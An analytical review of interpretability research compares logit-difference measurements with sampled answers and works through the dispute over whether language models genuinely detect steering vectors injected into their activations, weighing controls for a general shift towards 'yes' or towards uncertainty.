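If the model would reach the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote, its preference before the reasoning could still be a fair guide to that answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much the written reasoning affects the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table shows how often it then gave a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill is a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning,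 and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the text mattered more on tasks that were harder for the model, so a forced immediate answer is more likely to miss the computation that matters on those tasks. The pattern is probably real but less steep than the table suggests. When people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations, they put the rate at 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and zero on school mathematics. Also, a model's recovery from one bad step doesn't show that it could have answered correctly without any reasoning.

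Jia and Mu then looked inside Gemma for a sign of whether it would ignore the error or follow it. At each layer, they converted the residual stream into logits for the answer tokens, as if that layer were the last. The mean gap between the cases where Gemma ignored the error and those where it followed it was 0.017, which changes the odds by less than 2%. Classifiers trained on the residual stream around the faulty step did better. The best one was 79% accurate at telling whether the model would ignore the error, compared with 67% for always guessing that it would.

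The residual stream therefore contained information that the answer tokens' logits didn't reflect. This isn't surprising, since the next word in the middle of an explanation is rarely the answer. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the classifiers were trained and used three token positions, while the logits came from a fixed projection. Any of these differences could explain why the classifiers did better.

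### What the alternatives cost

The most direct alternative is to let the model write full replies and count the answers. This captures refusals, hedges and reversals, but it is much less sensitive than measuring the logit difference. For example, moving the logit difference from −6 to −4 raises the share of "Yes" answers only from 0.25% to 1.8%. Detecting that increase reliably would take several hundred replies in each condition, while the change in the logits is visible in a single run of the model.

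Researchers also have to classify the replies. In the study by Wang, Ma and colleagues, simple text matching identified the chosen option correctly in 55% of replies, compared with 99% for a model they trained on labelled examples. Written answers can also be too coarse. When Guo and colleagues read forecasts from the models' full replies, Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages, so its forecasts hardly distinguished one passage from another.

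Scoring whole sequences takes less compute. The investigator writes out possible answers, such as "Yes, it is" and "No, it isn't", and multiplies the token probabilities within each one. This takes one run per candidate and can separate "No, it isn't" from "No doubt". However, longer answers usually get lower probabilities, and the list will never contain every way of saying yes. If one candidate is the beginning of another, as "Yes" is of "Yes and no", the shorter one's probability includes the longer one's.

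For models that reason before answering, sampling the reasoning many times, with and without the intervention, comes closest to normal use. Fifty chains of 2,000 tokens require 100,000 generated tokens for one prompt in one condition. Testing 144 heads, the number in GPT-2 small, on 100 prompts would take more than a billion. Investigators can realistically do this only for a few interventions that they have already picked out using a measure that needs less computation.

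Resampling can also show how an intervention works. Suppose a steering vector raises the yes-no preference by 0.5 when the investigator keeps the reasoning fixed and adds the vector only at the answer. When the vector is active while the model writes new reasoning, the share of "Yes" answers rises from 20% to 70%, an increase of 2.2 in log-odds. In this case, most of the effect comes through what the model writes, and an experiment that kept the old reasoning would have missed that part.

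## The dispute over whether models detect injected thoughts

Researchers can add a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's residual stream and ask the model whether it notices anything. Some models sometimes say they do. Whether this counts as detection depends largely on how much the same vector shifts the model's preference for "yes" over "no" on unrelated questions.

### The experiment on Claude models

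Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the original experiment on Claude models made by his employer, Anthropic. He told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its neural network and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

Lindsey computed a vector for each word by recording the model's activations just before its reply to "Tell me about" followed by that word, and subtracting the average for other words. He added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, and then named the right concept.

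With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

It matters whether the model claims to detect a thought before or after it names the concept, because a model steered towards "bread" tends to talk about bread and might then notice that it is doing so. The yes-or-no question serves a similar purpose. Asked "What are you thinking about?", the model could answer "bread" just because the vector makes that word likely. The word "yes" has no obvious connection with bread, so Lindsey argues that a model that answers "yes" must first have registered something unusual about its own state.

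This argument fails if the vector makes "yes" more likely by itself. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also tried a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials, so the model probably wasn't claiming detection just so it could mention the concept.

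Another of his results is harder to interpret. When he asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, a rise of about 1.1 in log-odds. Only 2 of the 50 replies hinted at the injected concept. The model may have detected a disturbance, but a general shift towards "yes" could also explain the rise, because it would show up most clearly on a question the model already answered "yes" fairly often.

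### The same rise on "1+1=3"

Godet, in *Introspection or confusion?*, ran a simpler version of the experiment on Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 22 billion parameters. Godet measured the yes-no preference instead of counting answers. Godet took the difference between the activations for "HI! HOW ARE YOU?" and "Hi! How are you?" and added this vector at the last token of the prompt.

As the vector got stronger, the model's preference for "Yes" on "Do you detect an injected thought?" rose until it answered "Yes". Its preference for "Yes" on "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" rose in much the same way, and the two preferences followed similar patterns across layers. At a strength of about 6, the model answered "Yes" to the first question and "No" to the second, so someone who only counted answers would have concluded that the effect was specific to the first question.

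Here is how that can happen, with invented numbers. Suppose that a vector adds 4 to every yes-no preference.

| Question | Preference | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | −4 to 0 | 1.8% to 50% |
| First control | −6 to −2 | 0.25% to 12% |
| Second control | −10 to −6 | 0.005% to 0.25% |

The vector has shifted the logit difference by the same amount on all three questions. If the model always writes the likelier word, it answers "No" to both controls before and after the injection, so the answer rate doesn't change even for the control that moved from −6 to −2. If it samples words according to their probabilities, as in Lindsey's counts, a large enough sample would reveal that shift but probably not the one from −10 to −6.

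Lindsey's control therefore rules out a general push towards "yes" only if, before injection, some of his unrelated questions had a logit difference between "yes" and "no" close enough to zero for the push to change the answer. A "yes" rate near 0% doesn't show how far below zero the difference was. The same applies to the detection question, where no false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the logit difference before injection could be −3.5 or far lower.

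Godet acknowledges that results from small models don't settle what happens in larger ones. The results also don't hold for every vector. A commenter on Godet's post ran similar tests on the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model. For some concepts, such as "water", the preference for "yes" rose nearly equally on the detection and control questions. But at one strength of the "logic" vector, the larger model's preference moved towards "yes" on the detection question and slightly towards "no" on the control, which a push towards "yes" on every question would not produce.

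### The same shift in Llama, and a better task

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found an even closer match in Llama 3.1 8B. They added the vector only to the tokens of one sentence in the prompt, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. For comparison, they made the same injections and asked factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?"

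Injecting the vector shifted the preference for "yes" by nearly the same amount on the detection question and the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.01. The strongest injection at the first layer raised the preference by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. At most later layers, both preferences fell slightly, so the vector doesn't always favour "yes".

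This experiment also shows that correcting for the starting preference can make detection look better than it is. Hahami and colleagues report an adjusted detection accuracy of 97.3% for the strongest first-layer injection. But the injection raised the preference by 3.19, from −3.96 to −0.77, so on average the model still preferred "NO".

They then replaced the yes-or-no question with two tasks that a general push towards "yes" couldn't solve:

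- The model saw two sentences with injections of different strengths and had to say which was stronger. It was right up to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers swapped the strengths within each pair, so a preference for "1" or "2" would cancel out.
- The model saw ten sentences, one with an injection, and had to say which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Each sentence took its turn as the target.

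Both abilities appeared only for injections in the early layers and fell to about chance for injections in later layers. This is good evidence that information about where the injection happened reaches the answer, but weaker evidence that the model recognises an injection. The disturbed sentence may just stand out, in which case the model might give its number in response to many different questions. One could check this by asking which sentence is the longest and counting how often the model wrongly picks the disturbed one.

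Godet later tried a similar task and found that it worked surprisingly well. Godet accepted that something like introspection might be going on, but still thought it was hard to separate from noise.

### Fourteen models with different starting points

An independent researcher then ran the logit comparison on 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. The factual controls were questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", and the score was

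introspection score = change in detection preference − change in factual preference

A model that detects injections should have a positive score. The average was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. But individual models had large effects in both directions: +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B and +3.27 for Llama-3B, but −2.79 for OLMo-7B and −2.83 for Qwen-32B.

The confidence interval is much too narrow to apply to models in general. Even if the other ten models had all scored zero, an interval that treated each model as one observation would run from roughly −1 to +1. The average is close to zero because large effects cancel, so it doesn't rule out that some models detect injected thoughts.

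The researcher found that the further below zero a question's preference started, the more the injection raised it. We'd expect this if the injection erases part of whatever preference the model had, causing the drift towards zero described earlier for damaging patches. A strong enough vector can move the preference all the way to zero. One 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, steered at 25 times the strength researchers normally used for it, answered "yes" about half the time to detection and control questions alike.

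Drift also undermines the introspection score, as the figures for Qwen-32B show:

| Question | Starting preference | Change | Share of preference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | −2.4 | +0.72 | 70% |
| Factual | −8.9 | +3.55 | 60% |

Subtracting the changes gives a score of −2.83, but nearly all of this can come from the preferences' different starting points. If the injection had reduced both preferences to exactly 60% of their initial values, the score would still have been about −2.6. The negative score therefore does not establish that the injection affected everything except the question about injections. A model whose detection preference starts further from zero than its factual ones could get a positive score in the same way.

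Comparing questions with similar starting preferences mostly avoids this problem. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the average starting preferences were −25.1 for detection and −25.5 for the factual questions, and the score was −0.35. This score is better evidence against a detection effect than the much more negative score in Qwen-32B.

### Mismatched and inverted questions

The same researcher also tested whether the models could tell one injected concept from another. The question now named a concept, such as oceans, and the injected vector was either for that concept or for a very different one. A model that recognises the concept should move towards "yes" in the first case and stay with "no" in the second. No model showed a significant difference between the two cases.

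This counts against the claim that the models recognise what was injected. The researcher also takes it as evidence that the models have no internal representation of the injected state as such. I think that goes too far, because a model could detect a disturbance without being able to identify it. The test doesn't distinguish a model that noticed only a disturbance from one with a general shift towards "yes", since either might answer "yes" to both versions.

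The inverted questions were a better test of what kind of shift the vector causes. The researcher replaced the detection question with "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and the factual questions with ones whose answer is "yes", such as "Is the Earth round?" The table shows the yes-no preference expected under each explanation alone.

| Question | Push towards "Yes" | Drift towards zero | Detection |
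|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you detect an injected thought?" | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| "Is the Earth flat?" | Rises | Rises | Stays the same |
| "Was this a control trial?" | Rises | Falls if it starts above zero | Falls |
| "Is the Earth round?" | Rises | Falls | Stays the same |

The averages for single models were mixed, and the researcher suspects that the injection has at least two effects at once. The pattern was much clearer when he arranged the questions by starting preference instead. Large positive and large negative preferences both moved towards zero.

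A simple push towards "yes" can't explain all the results, because it would never move "Is the Earth round?" towards "No". But the drift towards uncertainty doesn't rule out detection, since a model could notice an injection and also become less certain about everything. If the model starts out believing that it is in a control trial, the inverted detection question can't distinguish detection from a general loss of certainty, because both would lower the preference for "yes". A larger fall on that question than on factual questions with the same starting preference would distinguish them.

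### Switching the vector off before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed the timing by removing the vector before asking about it. They added the vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a first message and a fixed reply, then removed it and asked about it in a second message. A transformer stores some of what it computes at earlier tokens in a KV cache, which later tokens can attend to. Once removed, the vector could affect the answer only through this cache. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the model couldn't infer the injection from strange output of its own.

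Researchers began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that "yes" came next. With a plain prompt, injection raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document on how transformers might access their earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without injection, the added text raised the probability of a false "yes" by only 0.6 percentage points.

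Other models responded differently to the document. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy with the document was 88.6%, averaged over trials with and without an injection. The document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the false positive rate rose to 97%.

The researchers also asked several kinds of control question. With the same description of the injection, responses to questions with a clear "yes" or "no" answer shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Responses to ambiguous questions, such as "Does pineapple belong on pizza?", shifted by at most 8 points. Responses to questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", shifted by up to 25.8 points.

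The result for clear questions would be weak evidence alone, because a large logit shift can barely change a probability near 0% or 100%. But the results for clear and ambiguous questions are quite informative together. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a change in log-odds from −4.8 to −0.4.

- If this were a general push of 4.4 towards "yes", an ambiguous question would go from 50% to almost 99%.
- If it were a general drift that erased nine tenths of every preference, a clear "no" at −10 would go to −1, or 27%.

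Neither happened, so neither a uniform push nor a uniform drift of the necessary size can explain the result. The vector could still affect some questions more than others for reasons unrelated to introspection. It clearly does so to some extent, because with some documents it moved the questions the model tends to get wrong more than it moved the detection question.

Random vectors of the same size raised "yes" on the detection questions by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors, so the size of the disturbance can't fully explain the effect. Lindsey had also found random vectors less effective. They produced 9 detections in 100 trials, even though they were much larger than his usual concept vectors. As in other steering experiments, though, random vectors may be too weak a control to rule out damage.

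### What the percentages look like as logits

vgel's blog post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* was the first version of this work and gives the probabilities for individual prompts. The table shows its results for the "cat" vector, with the change in log-odds added.

| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
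| Informative document | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Same, but with the wrong place for the injection | 3.3% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Filler text of the same length | 0.020% | 4.2% | 5.4 |
| Unrelated questions, informative document | 0.001% | 0.005% | 1.6 |

vgel concludes that the content of the document matters, because meaningless filler text produced only 4.2%. In log-odds, however, the filler produced a slightly larger shift than the document did. The final percentage was lower because the model started with a much firmer "no". On these figures, the document's main advantage over filler was to bring the starting preference closer to zero.

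The prompt that gave the wrong place for the injection is better evidence that content matters. Drift alone would make the shift somewhat smaller there, because the preference started closer to zero. But if the injection had erased the same share of the preference as with the accurate document, the shift would have been about 3.5 instead of the observed 2.1.

On the unrelated questions, vgel found no significant shift towards "yes", but the odds of "yes" rose about fivefold. Because the probabilities are rounded, the shift in log-odds could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4. Even a shift of 2.4 is less than half the shift on the detection question with the same document. The effect of the injection therefore seems partly general, but most of it does not appear on the unrelated questions.

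### The argument over the set-up

Theia Pearson-Vogel, the lead author of *Latent Introspection*, objected that the 14-model replication had tested something different. Its code kept the vector active at every token after the injection point, including those where the model answered, which could directly raise the probability of "yes" or of the injected concept. The replication's author had already raised an objection of his own, that controls measured in probabilities can hide large logit shifts. He thinks it is cleaner to compare logit changes on the detection and factual questions, measuring each change from the model's starting preference on that question.

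Both criticisms seem right to me, but neither is decisive. Hahami and colleagues injected the vector only into an earlier sentence and still found almost identical shifts on all questions, so switching the vector off doesn't guarantee an effect specific to the detection question. Converting vgel's probabilities to log-odds reduces the detection question's advantage but doesn't remove it. The two sides also used different models, and replies to the same prompt can vary greatly between models.

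Pearson-Vogel's other argument is that the model can identify the concept after the vector is removed. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in random order, asked which one they had injected, and read the score for each number near the end of the network. They measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's answers, which would be 0 bits if the two were unrelated and 3.17 bits if the answers were always right. It was 1.05 bits with the informative document and 1.66 bits with the best of 24 prompts.

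A general shift towards "yes" or towards uncertainty could not produce this. But the results behind the average varied widely by concept. With the informative document, the model picked "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, but also 43% of the time overall. It almost never picked "cats" or "bread". Detection was at chance with the prompt that worked best for identifying concepts, so a model can carry information about a concept without being able to say that anyone injected it.

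Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results don't show the model monitoring its own states. The injected representation may persist until the model uses it to answer a later question. They also cite Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who found that models can't reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to the input text. They point out that this failure might mean only that the model detects a disturbance but misidentifies its source.

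### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect that something has happened but not what it was. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen claimed detection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model claimed detection in trials without an injection, although there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

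The models named the right concept much less often, in at most about 14% of coherent replies. Qwen's wrong answers were "apple" 75% of the time, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If Qwen had partial access to the injected concept, we'd expect more of its wrong answers to resemble the right one.

Two further experiments separated detection from identification. In one, the researchers put the concept into the model's own earlier reply, so that it read "Bread." instead of "Ok." This improved identification more than detection at every layer. In the other, they stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but at many layers the model mentioned the injected concept much less often. Continued steering evidently helps the model name the concept, but at least in Qwen, it isn't necessary for the model to claim detection. The objection about timing therefore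 matters less for yes-or-no answers.

They also tried several kinds of control, including 20 short questions that should get a "no", such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" Steering usually produced "yes" to these less than 3% of the time. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", where Qwen's rate reached 22.7%, perhaps for the same reason that it kept saying "apple". Qwen had also wrongly answered "yes" to two questions without steering. With steering, it said "yes" to them 54.0% and 51.5% of the time, which is what drift towards zero would produce. However, the researchers asked each question only once without steering, so Qwen's starting preference is unknown.

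The more revealing controls copied the format of the detection prompt:

- They showed the model a conversation with another AI model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that one. At many layers, the steered model said "yes" about as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model.
- They said they could give the model the feeling of having hands, and asked whether it had hands it could feel. At one setting with high detection rates, Qwen said "yes" 29% of the time.
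- They asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At the same setting, Qwen said "yes" 16.3% of the time. Without steering, it always said "no".

These results show that ordinary factual questions can rule out a strong tendency to say "yes" to everything, but not a tendency to accept strange claims in this particular format. Lederman and Mahowald therefore discount the layers where the model made as many claims about another model as about itself. At the remaining layers, detection rates were higher than the rates for hands or the cow.

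The difference in answer rates doesn't measure how much of the effect is genuine detection. Before any injection, the model may already be closer to "yes" on the question about an injected thought, because that is more plausible than a president injecting thoughts into a cow. A fairer control would be a false claim in the same format for which the model starts equally close to "yes".

Their measurements inside the models partly address this concern. They converted the residual stream at each layer into scores for "yes" and "no". On trials where the model denied detecting anything, injection often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, but the ratio fell again near the output. On the short factual questions, steering mostly left the ratio the same or lowered it. This is evidence, independent of answer rates, against a general push toward "yes" in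 these two models. But it doesn't rule out such a push for strange claims in the same format, where the answer rates were most worrying.

An earlier version of the paper treated the gap between a model's claims about itself and its claims about another model as evidence of "direct access" to internal states. The authors are now less confident in this. The prompt about the other model was longer, and when they wrote a similarly long prompt about the model itself, detection at the early layers also fell. With a short prompt about another model, a gap often remained, but it was smaller. Much of the original gap apparently came from prompt length.

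### What the mechanism shows

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked for the cause inside Gemma 3 27B. They asked whether the concept vectors the model detects are just those that happen to point along a direction that favours "yes".

They divided 500 concepts into those the model detected often and those it detected rarely, and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors. If this direction alone determined detection, then changing an often-detected concept's value along it to that of a rarely detected concept should make detection fail. The detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. But keeping the original value and swapping the rest of the vector lowered the rate almost as much, to 44.4%, so at least one other direction must matter.

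They also subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the result in both directions. If a vector works by pushing the model towards "yes", its reverse should push the model towards "no". Yet for 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts, the model detected the injection in both directions. This is good evidence against a simple linear push, but not against drift, because a disturbance in either direction could weaken a firm "no". Lindsey's result that reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals, at a suitable strength, is ambiguous in the same way.

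Macar and colleagues propose a two-stage mechanism. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in various directions. These features suppress later ones, called gates, that normally make the model answer "no". On this account, the injection produces a "yes" by removing the support for "no".

How strongly this supports detection depends on what else the gates do. If they promote "no" as an answer to many kinds of questions, suppressing them would cause a general loss of confidence. If they mainly promote denials of injected thoughts, the mechanism is much closer to a detector. Measuring how the gates affect "Is the Earth flat?" and the question about hands would help distinguish these possibilities.

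How the ability develops during training is also relevant to the dispute. The base version of Gemma, before further training, claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials whether or not one had been injected, so it was not detecting injections. In OLMo, another open model, false positives fell to around zero only after training on pairs of better and worse replies, while some true detections remained. Training therefore evidently changed more than a model's willingness to report an injection.

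Macar and colleagues also raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% by removing a direction associated with refusals, though false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, without increasing false positives.

The trained vector could increase detection while keeping false positives low even if it were only a general push towards "yes". Suppose the preference for "yes" over "no", measured as a logit difference, is −12 without an injection and −3 with one. Adding 4 to both gives −8 and +1, so the probability of "yes" rises from about 5% to 73% on injected trials and stays below 0.1% on the others. The low false positive rate shows that the model already responded differently to the two kinds of trial, but that difference could come from detecting the injection or from a general shift towards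 "yes" that injections cause on any question. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to add the trained vector while asking control questions with the same starting preference, with and without an injected concept.
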